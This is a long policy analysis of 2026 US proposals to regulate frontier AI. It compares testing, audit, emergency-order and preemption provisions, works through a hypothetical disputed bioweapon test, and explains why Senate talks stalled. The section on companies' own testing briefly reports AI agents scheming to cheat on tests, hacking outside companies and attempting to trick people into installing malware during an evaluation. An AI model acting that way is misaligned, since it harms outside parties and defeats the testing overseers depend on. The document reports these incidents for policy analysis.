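| Senate draft, as reported | The developer, and government auditors if the commerce secretary sends them | No general requirement reported | No duty reported | "The U.S. government" | Not reported; the company could challenge a block |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI, plus certified outside assessors | Yes, once CAISI is ready | Safety plans, CAISI's findings and the developer's reply | Nobody; the developer decides | No block to review |
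| Anthropic's bill, published in October | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Yes, periodically | A report on each new frontier model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, and licensed verifiers at the largest companies | Yes, with more duties for larger companies | Safety plans, test results, redacted audits and assessments | The commerce secretary | To lift a final order: that it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful |
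| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside each company | Yes, before internal or external use | More than at present; the press release gives no details | The commerce secretary | Not covered in either account |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Not covered in either account | The government, by refusing approval | Not covered in either account |

The July FRONTIER text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's June framework. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier.

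The audit would check whether the company had followed its plan, while the verifier would judge whether the plan was good enough. A plan would pass if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, so the plan for a sufficiently useful model could pass even if the model still posed a considerable danger. The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

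The FRONTIER Act addresses Bullock's worry about lenient auditors by licensing verifiers. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be poorly protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue a verifier, because they could do so only over deaths or serious injuries and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Keeping verifiers honest would therefore depend almost entirely on the threat of losing their licences.

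Bullock also thought the earlier House draft left it unclear what would happen if a company's safeguards were inadequate. The July text partly fixes this. A developer that refused to hire a verifier or answer its report could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. Commerce could write rules that made some corrections mandatory. Otherwise the government's main tool would be an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes the same gap between what the government would be told and what it could do, since three of the four events a developer must report need not involve any harm, while the government can act only on large dangers.

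The SAFE AI Act would go further by requiring models to meet safety standards set by the government and letting the commerce secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues thought these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They considered the bill the strongest of the three, but worried that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. However, the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

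The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model could be released. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach. In July, Bullock had similarly called the June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 a de facto licensing regime. If they are right, officials already had some practical control over releases by late 2026, and Congress had to decide whether to put that control under a law with a procedure and a right of appeal.

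OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits in September but did not publicly back the emergency orders. Anthropic's own bill shares much with the FRONTIER Act, including the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds, but gives the decision to a judge. Huang said no new laws were needed, which would apply to every bill in the table.

The companies' general positions are the best available guide to their views on the December bills. The SAFE AI Act is the closest to Amodei's proposals. He called for embedded evaluators on September 12 and proposed speed limits on AI that improves itself in his November 30 essay. He also promised that Anthropic would support bills that fitted his principles or try to amend them. The MONITOR Act conflicts directly with OpenAI's June blueprint, which would leave release decisions to developers. OpenAI has since accepted that governments might set a point at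 which development should stop, so its view of licensing may have changed too.

### A disputed test before launch

To illustrate the differences, suppose that two weeks before launching a new model, a large developer runs its last test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. People with no special training do much better on the hard steps with the model's help than without it. The head of the testing team wants to delay the launch. Other managers dispute the result with three objections, each of which could be right: the group was small, the testers had switched off the safeguards ordinary users would face, and most of the answers are in textbooks.

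The Senate terms, as Reuters reported them, would leave something open at every step.

| Step | What the reported terms provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The company gets the result | A duty to take reasonable steps | Whether it must tell the government, and whether launching despite the result could be reasonable |
| The commerce secretary gets involved | A power to ask for proof | How the secretary would hear of the result, and how soon the company must answer |
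| Outsiders repeat the test | A power to send government auditors | Who they are, whether they may test without safeguards, and whether the launch must wait |
| The auditors and the company disagree | Nothing | Whose result counts, and who has to prove what |
| The government considers a block | A power over "certain" unsafe models | Which official decides, on what evidence, and whether a judge must agree first |
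| The company goes to court | A right to challenge the decision | What the judge must find, and whether the block stays in force meanwhile |
| The company launches anyway | Nothing | Whether there is any penalty |

The second row matters most here, because if the company keeps the result to itself, the secretary may never have a reason to use any of the powers listed below it. A conscientious company would probably report the result, but such companies are also the least likely to need a law.

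Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would probably already be evaluating the model, assuming it had the staff. It could reach its own view of the danger and recommend a delay. The company could then publish CAISI's findings with its own reply and launch on schedule. Customers, journalists and courts would know about the dispute, which might make most companies wait. But if CAISI missed its deadline, the company could launch without an official finding.

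Under Anthropic's bill, evaluations would be periodic, so one might not be under way during those two weeks. Even if an evaluator reported the danger in time, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before launch day, under a legal standard whose meaning experts disputed. The company's lawyers would probably focus on the word "imminent". Building a biological weapon can take months, so they could argue that no attack was close even if the model would make one easier.

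The FRONTIER Act would make that argument harder to sustain. Its July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm, and an imminent one as "present or impending". On a natural reading, the risk would be present as soon as people could use the model, even if an attack was still months away.

Under that text, the company's test result would not count as a reportable "critical safety incident", because nobody had stolen the model, lost control of it or suffered harm. The company would have to publish the result, but could wait until launch day. Any earlier warning would have to come from the verifier, which could demand the company's unredacted records. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

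The secretary could then issue a provisional order. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary another 30 to decide. A provisional order could last at most 45 days, so the launch might slip by about a month even if the company turned out to be right. To keep the model off the market longer, the secretary would need to make a written finding and issue a final order, renewable every 90 days. Violating either order could cost $10 million a day.

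Until a final order was issued, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. After that, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which Anthropic's bill would also use, but the judge would decide only whether the secretary had acted lawfully and with a reasoned basis. If the evidence was a small test with several plausible explanations, a cautious secretary could probably defend an order under that standard, while a government that had to convince the judge afresh might well lose.

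The managers' point about textbooks would also matter, because the FRONTIER Act excludes help that people could already get in much the same form elsewhere. The act doesn't count other AI models as an existing source, so a company could cite a textbook in its defense but not a competitor's chatbot. Without that restriction, each developer could defend itself by pointing to the previous developer's mistake.

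Once the SAFE AI Act was fully in force, government evaluators would be working inside the company and would probably hear of the result the same day. During the first 18 months, however, the secretary would have emergency powers but no evaluators to advise on when to use them. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, because Commerce would have 180 days to write its licensing rules and developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. Under either kind of law, the government could have to rely on companies to disclose problems voluntarily for the first year or more.

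The MONITOR Act would reverse the default by barring the model from sale until it was approved. The company could dispute the test for as long as it liked, but it could not sell the model in the meantime. Under the AI Safety Board bill, the board would get the model a month before the company's final test, which would give it enough time to run its own.

The proposals differ most on whether a model can be released while people are still arguing about the test. Releasing a model by mistake could help somebody build a weapon, and switching it off later would not take back what that person had learned. Holding a model back by mistake costs the company money and delays any good the model would do. A few weeks' delay seems reasonable in this case, but less so if false alarms are common, or if officials use them to punish a company they dislike, as Anthropic had some reason to fear.

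### Evidence on companies' own testing

The incidents of summer 2026 made it harder to argue that companies' own testing was sufficient. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers listed reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and called these events a warning shot. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing what its agents could do to computer systems and did not realise for several days what they were doing to systems outside the company.

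This is strong evidence about supervision but weaker evidence for testing before release. The models at Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, so a power only to block releases, like the one Rozen's sources described, would not have stopped them. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a company uses a model internally, and the July FRONTIER text would let the secretary restrict internal use and even development. In this respect, both bills fit the summer's events better than the reported Senate draft.

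Companies' published safety plans vary in quality too. Bullock wrote that Musk's xAI had complied with California's transparency law by publishing a "barebones" plan that described its precautions only briefly and in general terms. He saw no realistic way for the state to demand more. Outsiders can't tell from such a thin document whether the testing behind it was poor.

Some companies do find problems and act on them. Meta held its Muse agent back for months over safety and security, and Anthropic disclosed several intrusions by its own models. Third Way, although it wants mandatory vetting, described most developers as responsible and cooperative in sharing models with CAISI. But these examples don't show how many problems the same companies miss, since a missed problem usually comes to light only when it hurts someone.

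The government's judgement also has a mixed record. Bullock wrote that whether the June order against Fable 5 was wise depended on whom one believed about how serious the vulnerability that prompted it was. He thought the government had apparently been taken by surprise and had improvised with powers designed for other purposes. Supporters of a strong regulator can argue that a permanent testing body would have done better, though opponents can answer that the same officials would have run it.

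The most useful new evidence would come from paired tests, in which a company and an outside team examine the same model separately and record their conclusions before seeing each other's. After a dozen or so models, Congress could see how often the outsiders found a serious danger the company had missed, and how often they raised a false alarm. A duty of care with occasional inspections might be enough if the outsiders rarely found anything new, but if they regularly did, leaving the tests to the developer would be hard to justify.

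Someone outside the company would need more than test results to learn how it responds to bad ones. They would need to see which warnings reached senior managers, how often those warnings changed a launch date, and whether the company changed the test after a bad result. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could collect this information if the companies let them publish it. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, so a comparison across more developers could begin in 2027.

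## Whether a federal law should override state laws

Any federal law on frontier models would overlap with laws that California, New York and Illinois had already enacted. Congress therefore had to choose between replacing the state rules and setting a minimum that states could exceed. Replacing the state rules was also the main thing Congress could offer AI companies in return for new duties.

### The state laws at stake

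The three main state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, on which OpenAI had based its June blueprint. SB 315 was the last to become law. In early June, DLA Piper still expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign it (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). By September 3, the laws' main sponsors were describing all three as enacted (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, 2026).

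California then added two laws about the people who check AI systems. LaCasse reported that Governor Newsom had enacted both.

| Law | Status by December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enacted in 2025 | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted in 2025 | Broadly the same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in May 2026, enacted by September | Broadly the same, plus compulsory independent audits |
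| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | A state agency designates independent organisations to assess frontier models, with a 2028 deadline |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | A state registry of AI auditors by 2029; unregistered firms may not sell the audits it covers |

These laws are fairly modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding proposals failed while those close to what companies already did became law. California's SB 1047, which would have required a "kill switch" for shutting models down, was vetoed in 2024, and neither of the state's new laws includes that requirement. The penalties are also small. The three frontier laws cap a company's total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

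### What companies would gain or lose

ARI (2025) opposes overriding state AI laws, but its report describes what the industry would gain in principle from preemption. Small and medium-sized companies would avoid high compliance costs, businesses would know which rules applied to them, and American developers could compete abroad more easily.

The point about small companies is stronger for AI laws in general than for the frontier laws, which apply mainly to the largest developers. A federal law would also bring those developers limited immediate savings, because the three laws are similar. A company that has written a safety plan for California has already done much of the work needed to comply with New York's law.

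A federal law could cost developers more in fines than the state laws do. The House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that cared only about fines would have preferred to stay under the state laws.

Preemption would protect large developers from new state laws, such as the frontier safety bill proposed in Massachusetts. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that in July the two companies were backing different versions of that bill. Anthropic's version, unlike OpenAI's, required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. (The Information reported a four-month interval, which may come from another draft.) By September, however, Lehane was listing independent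 audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI supported.

If Massachusetts required tests every six months, Illinois had its own audit rules and California had its own registry, a developer might need several assessments of the same model. An auditor who met Illinois's requirements might not be able to sell the same service in California. These duties would rarely contradict each other, since a company can usually follow the strictest one everywhere, but one state's legislature would then be setting the rule for the whole country.

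Preemption could fail in two ways. If Congress passed nothing, developers would face only state laws. If it passed safety rules that did not override state laws, developers would face both. The second outcome is worse for a company interested mainly in lower costs, which therefore has a reason to oppose a federal safety law that leaves state laws in place. A company that wants safety rules to bind its competitors, or that believes its own warnings about catastrophe, could still prefer such a law to none.

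### The arguments for one national rule

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who led the House draft, argued in a joint article that AI risks "don't stop at state lines" and that protection should not depend on a person's zip code. A model built in California is sold everywhere, so people in states without a safety law have as much reason to want protection as Californians do. When the two introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, their cosponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork", according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

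OpenAI focused more on security. Lehane wrote that the company would rather have technical assessments required at the federal level, where policymakers can set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. Someone testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon may need classified knowledge to judge the model's answers, and a state agency would have trouble providing it.

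This is a good reason for the federal government to do the most sensitive testing, but a weaker reason to override the rest of a state law, because California does not need classified information to make a company publish a safety plan or protect a whistleblower.

### The arguments for leaving the states free

In June 2025, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked the Senate to "let states function as the laboratories of democracy", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Their states had already passed AI laws, including a Tennessee law protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices and a Texas ban on using AI to create child pornography.

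The safety groups mainly objected that Congress might replace a strong rule with a weak one. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. He said the June draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. In September, ARI and 19 other groups asked Senate leaders for a strong federal minimum that states could add to.

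In a statement preserved by Capitol Releases, one organisation welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted its sponsors to ensure that state laws stayed in force until "their federal replacements are ready". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen doubted that the federal government had the staff to enforce the June draft. Without that staff, he said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the measures would be "just words on paper".

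The CSIS findings weaken both sides' claims somewhat. If only laws close to industry practice survive in the states, companies have less to fear from a patchwork of state laws than they suggest, and the public would lose less protection if Congress overrode the laws in force in 2026. But the states were also getting stricter. SB 53 did not require an audit, Illinois added that requirement within a year, and Massachusetts was considering regular testing. The public would lose most from an override because it would stop states from making their laws stricter, and companies would value it for the same reason.

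### From the moratorium to the House draft

The first big attempt at preemption offered no federal safety rules in return. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senate rules restrict measures in such bills that have little to do with the budget, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving additional federal broadband money. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, opponents included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

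Many technology leaders supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. Google and OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate AI instead of the states, according to Reuters' *Debate over future of US AI regulation hinges on broadband funding* (2025). Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in The New York Times in June 2025 that the moratorium was too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

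Cruz and Blackburn's compromise on a five-year moratorium collapsed during a 27-hour voting session. Blackburn joined Cantwell, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Susan Collins of Maine in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only no vote.

Preemption was less unpopular than the count suggests, since Cruz himself must have voted with the 99. Once the deal had fallen apart, its supporters had little reason to go on record for a losing measure. Still, an override with nothing in return could not hold even the Republican votes it needed. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep trying, and by November Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state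 enforcement of AI laws*).

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state laws. LawAI wrote that he persuaded Trahan, who said that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Their 269-page draft, published on June 4, 2026, combined the override with safety duties much like those later included in the FRONTIER Act.

The override would apply to state laws "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model, and the draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and the main safety duties would expire at the same time. State laws on the use of AI would remain in force, as would general laws that also apply to AI.

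Press accounts conflict on whether the draft would override the three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner wrote that it would not override Illinois's SB 315, among others. But a document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, and DLA Piper also thought it could preempt them. Trahan's office is the better source on its own bill. "Federalize" was more than a euphemism for preemption, because state attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcing the new federal standards, but the states would have lost the power to tighten them.

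The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no", and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". ARI had already been running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

The industry objected to the duties that would accompany the override. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort in general but criticized its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules that could expose trade secrets. NetChoice's public position was therefore to keep the override and soften the duties. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had both paired an override with mandatory testing in their June proposals.

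A competing package from Blackburn and the White House offered protections for children and creators in return for limits on state law. Blackburn's spokesperson said the package was not "blanket pre-emption" of AI or child safety laws, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026).

### From the FRONTIER Act to the December bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan narrowed the clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. According to a press release from Trahan, the clause would now override state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal framework addressed. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft.

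But the sponsors had also dropped the three-year limit on the override. ARI complained that the new clause would restrict the states permanently. An override that expires gives the industry a reason to return to Congress and negotiate, but under a permanent one, anyone who wants stricter rules has to do that instead.

Public Knowledge also signed the September letter asking senators to let states go beyond the federal rules. It could support the FRONTIER Act as a good compromise and still prefer a better one, so a group that accepts preemption in one bill may not want it in the next.

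The Senate draft reportedly took the narrower approach of stopping states from enforcing their laws on certain AI risks. Some coverage made it sound much broader. Stan, for example, wrote that it would "override state AI laws" but didn't mention the limit Reuters had reported.

OpenAI had softened its public demands by September 9, when Lehane published a post that did not ask for preemption by name. He hoped that states would converge on common safeguards, which Congress could "ultimately codify", and added that harmonisation did not mean freezing the requirements. But he referred readers to the June blueprint, which includes the federal override of state laws, so OpenAI had probably not abandoned it.

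Anthropic moved toward overriding state laws for a time. Its autumn bill contained an override that Amodei later called too broad, and by December he wanted federal rules mainly to set a minimum standard.

Hashim and colleagues noted on December 4 that none of the three leading bills, the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would preempt stronger state laws. They called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act had removed preemption, the part of the original bargain that mattered most to the industry, which may be one reason Obernolte had not signed on. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor, so the bills are better evidence of what Democrats would now demand than of what Congress would pass.

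Anthropic would probably accept federal safety rules without preemption, judging by Amodei's latest statements. OpenAI might too, since it has endorsed several state laws that came with no federal override, and Lehane did not make preemption a condition of supporting a federal bill. But he has not said that he would accept federal and state duties together, which a law without preemption could require. NetChoice disliked audits even with a federal override, and its statement gives no sign that it would agree to them without one.

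### Catastrophic risk only, or AI in general

A clause's scope determines who benefits from it and who has reason to oppose it. The table shows how each version would affect four kinds of state rule. The entries are inferred from the descriptions of each clause, and a court might interpret some clauses differently.

| State rule | 2025 compromise moratorium | June House draft | July FRONTIER Act | Senate draft, as reported | December bills |
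|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans for frontier models, as in SB 53 | Paused | Overridden | Overridden on risks the federal law covers | Not enforceable on certain risks | Stays if stronger |
| Public summaries of training data, as in California's AB 2013 | Paused | Overridden | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Rules on companion chatbots for children | Probably exempt | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
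| Rules on AI in hiring and firing | Paused | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

A broad preemption clause helps thousands of businesses, including employers and app makers that will never build a frontier model. The safety duties offered in return fall on about five companies. A broad clause therefore appeals to trade groups, whose smaller members would get relief from state laws without taking on new duties, but it also unites parents' groups, unions, musicians and governors against the bill. Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the 2025 moratorium would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

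Under a narrow clause, the companies that take on federal duties are the same ones that escape state duties. OpenAI or Anthropic could reasonably accept that exchange. A trade group would have less reason to, because its smaller members would gain almost nothing. Narrowing the clause also ends the opposition of most groups whose concerns lie elsewhere, as it did with Public Knowledge. It does little to win over groups that care mainly about catastrophic risk, because the state laws it would still override are the ones they fought for.

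A preemption clause can also be too narrow to help a developer much. SB 53 requires a single safety plan that covers several kinds of catastrophe. If Congress overrode state law only on biological and nuclear threats, the risks Cruz named in public, a company would still have to write the California plan for cyberattacks and loss of control, and could omit little more than a few sections.

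## Why no bill was introduced before the election

Any senator can introduce a bill in a few minutes on any day the Senate is sitting, without permission from the committee, the other party or the president. Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune could therefore have put their text on the public record in September, even if it had no chance of becoming law. They did not, and people close to the talks gave different reasons for the delay.

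### The quarrel over testing and rulemaking

Cruz blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement when he and Klobuchar confirmed the standstill to Everett and Gold. Other evidence supports that explanation, though it also suited Cruz, who decided when to hold a markup and would look better sharing the failure with the Democrats than bearing it alone as chair. Thune had told Kight six days earlier that the Democrats wanted mandatory testing and that Cantwell wanted rulemaking authority for the Commerce Department. Thune had the same interest in blaming the Democrats, but Cantwell's own positions were consistent with his account. She had publicly called for compulsory testing on September 9, and her October principles included mandatory safety standards.

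Klobuchar may have been closer to a deal than her party was. Kight reported that she was trying to sign up more Democratic cosponsors, including Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware, before reintroducing the older Thune-Klobuchar bill. In *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported that Thune said he had spoken with her about the bill on the night of September 12 and was working with Cruz to reintroduce it "hopefully soon". They wrote that it would force frontier developers to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight, which is close to how Rozen's sources described the Senate draft. The bill and the draft were probably versions of one text, in which case Thune's two sticking points apply to both.

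The cosponsors mattered because most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and the Republicans had too few seats to supply them alone. A bill with Klobuchar as its only Democrat and the committee's top Democrat openly against it would have shown publicly how far the senators were from 60. Waiting kept the text private and easier to change.

The Democrats also had a reason to wait for the election. The majority party names the Senate's committee chairs, and Cantwell, the top Democrat on Commerce, would be first in line to replace Cruz if her party won the majority. A Democrat who accepted optional testing in September would have conceded mandatory testing, which the party might hope to write into its own bill in January, although Trump would still be president and could veto it.

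### Trump's opposition and Thune's reading of it

Trump publicly opposed any AI law. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and he had dismissed fears about AI safety as a "hoax". Kight and colleagues wrote that he insisted he should have sole authority to regulate the technology. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) likewise reported that the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence" in Washington.

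Thune thought Trump was more flexible than he sounded. He told Kight that the president was "not really dug in" and was reacting partly to "paranoia and noise around the subject". He thought Trump would rather have companies work out how to secure their systems than have Congress or the administration do it. Thune had talked to Trump privately, so he knew more than most people, but they had talked a few weeks before the interview, so probably before Trump's post of September 14. Thune also had a reason to sound hopeful, because Republican senators would be more likely to support his bill if they thought the president might sign it.

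Trump's next move fit Thune's account of his preferences but gave little sign that he would accept a law. On September 29 he signed a voluntary accord with AI executives and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Two weeks earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that "we may need to do something", but added that guardrails already existed and that corporate responsibility was a big part of the answer. At the White House he pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

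Trump's resistance made it harder for the parties to agree. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a Republican senator who expected a veto had little reason to concede mandatory testing to the Democrats and then defend the concession at home. Trump could have this effect without threatening anyone. Still, the talks continued for two weeks after his post, which suggests that his opposition limited what Cruz and Thune could offer but did not end the negotiation.

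Trump's objection also fit the Senate draft poorly. The reported terms would have let his own commerce secretary demand proof from developers and send in auditors, which could have been useful to a president who wanted to control AI himself. He seems to have disliked the alarm about AI and the idea of fixed rules more than he disliked government power over the companies.

### The calendar

The Senate returned from a five-week break on September 14, seven weeks before the midterms. On September 16, Everett and Gold thought the chance of action before the election was nearly gone. Kennedy told them that his own "kill switch" bill, which he was promoting that day, seemed the only workable idea in the near term.

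Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. House Republican leaders gave no sign that they would. Obernolte, the lead Republican on the FRONTIER Act, told Kight and colleagues that he did not know whether "staying in more weeks in September" would be the catalyst for legislation. His doubt is more persuasive than an opponent of regulation's would be, because he had his own bill waiting and so had reason to want more time.

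The short calendar explains why no bill could pass, but it is a poor explanation for why nobody introduced one, since three weeks was plenty of time to file a text that companies and advocates had already read. Its main effect was probably to reduce the pressure to reach a deal. Once it was clear that the House would leave town and that the Senate could not enact a bill alone, neither party lost much by waiting for the lame duck session.

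### How much the industry's divisions mattered

Punchbowl's anonymous sources blamed the delay on disagreements with Anthropic. Thune, who took part in the talks, instead cited two demands from Democrats. Both accounts could be partly true, because Anthropic and the Democrats both wanted mandatory testing. But the bill Anthropic circulated was closer to Thune's position on rulemaking than to Cantwell's. Even if Anthropic had dropped every objection in September, Cantwell would still have wanted both demands met, and Klobuchar would still have needed cosponsors.

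The divisions could have mattered indirectly. A senator who wanted compulsory testing could cite Amodei, one who wanted to move quickly could cite OpenAI, and one who wanted no law could cite Huang. If the industry had agreed on mandatory testing, it might have been politically easier for Cruz and Thune to accept it. Agreement might even have persuaded Trump, who was plainly willing to listen to the chief executives. But industry support had not been enough to save the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

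The companies' disagreements therefore probably made a compromise somewhat harder to reach and caused some delay, but the dispute between the parties, with Trump behind it, would have held the bill up anyway. Dated copies of the Senate draft would help test this judgement. If they show that the negotiators settled on a disclosure rule or a form of injunction and then removed it after Anthropic commented, Anthropic played a larger part than Thune's account suggests.

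### The June order

The administration had been building a voluntary alternative since the spring. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one because he feared it could dull America's technological edge, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The order called for a framework under which developers could choose to give the government up to 30 days to check a new model for security risks, down from 90 days in an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico as calling the cut "the AI industry's latest victory in its push to avert heavier federal oversight".

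Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that national security agencies could get early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities, but that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. The order, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also provides for classified benchmarks, which would let officials test for dangerous skills without publishing the questions.

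Companies that later disagreed about the Senate draft welcomed the order. Kent Walker, Google's head of public affairs, called it an "important step forward", and Anthropic used nearly the same words, according to an AFP story in Aletihad (2026). Their praise is weak evidence of their views on compulsory rules, since a voluntary review with no power to block requires only some of a company's time and staff.

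Four months later the framework was still secret. Gold (2026) reported on October 6, in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, that two Democratic senators had written to administration officials asking how far the industry had influenced the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable for tests that deal with cyberattacks, but it is harder to justify for the basic rules, such as which models qualify and what happens to the findings. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether a company that claims to take part is doing much.

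### The White House accord

Trump and the executives signed the accord a few hours after Semafor reported the standstill in the Senate. Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to use the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for his AI company, Huang for Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Microsoft did not sign the accord.

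Unlike the June framework, the accord is public. Trump posted it on Truth Social as one page of text and one page of signatures. The companies promised four layers of checks on their frontier models.

The innermost layer is the company's own controls, which should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment and keep it from breaking into computer systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

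The accord originally had no dates. The companies and the White House task force on AI agreed on some on December 3, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Promise in the accord | Date agreed in December | What a company could still decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | A roadmap by December 31, 2026, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | How strict the standards are |
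| Internal team | In place by December 31, 2026 | How large it is and whether it can delay a launch |
| External auditor | Hired by December 31, 2026 | When the auditor finishes |
| Board committee | A first compliance meeting by January 31, 2027, as an aim | What the committee does about a bad report |

The last column is inferred from the wording of the commitments, except for the auditor, where Stan notes that no date is set for finishing the work. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve. The auditor commitment might change little for Anthropic, which was already working with embedded evaluators by late November. It could change more for Nvidia and Meta, which had shown less public enthusiasm for outside checks.

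### If a company breaks its promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. The press summary *Media Monitor* (2026) reports a Newsweek commentary's argument that morality was perhaps the last word one would associate with corporate boardrooms. A company that misses a deadline faces no fine, and no court can order it to hire an auditor based on the accord alone.

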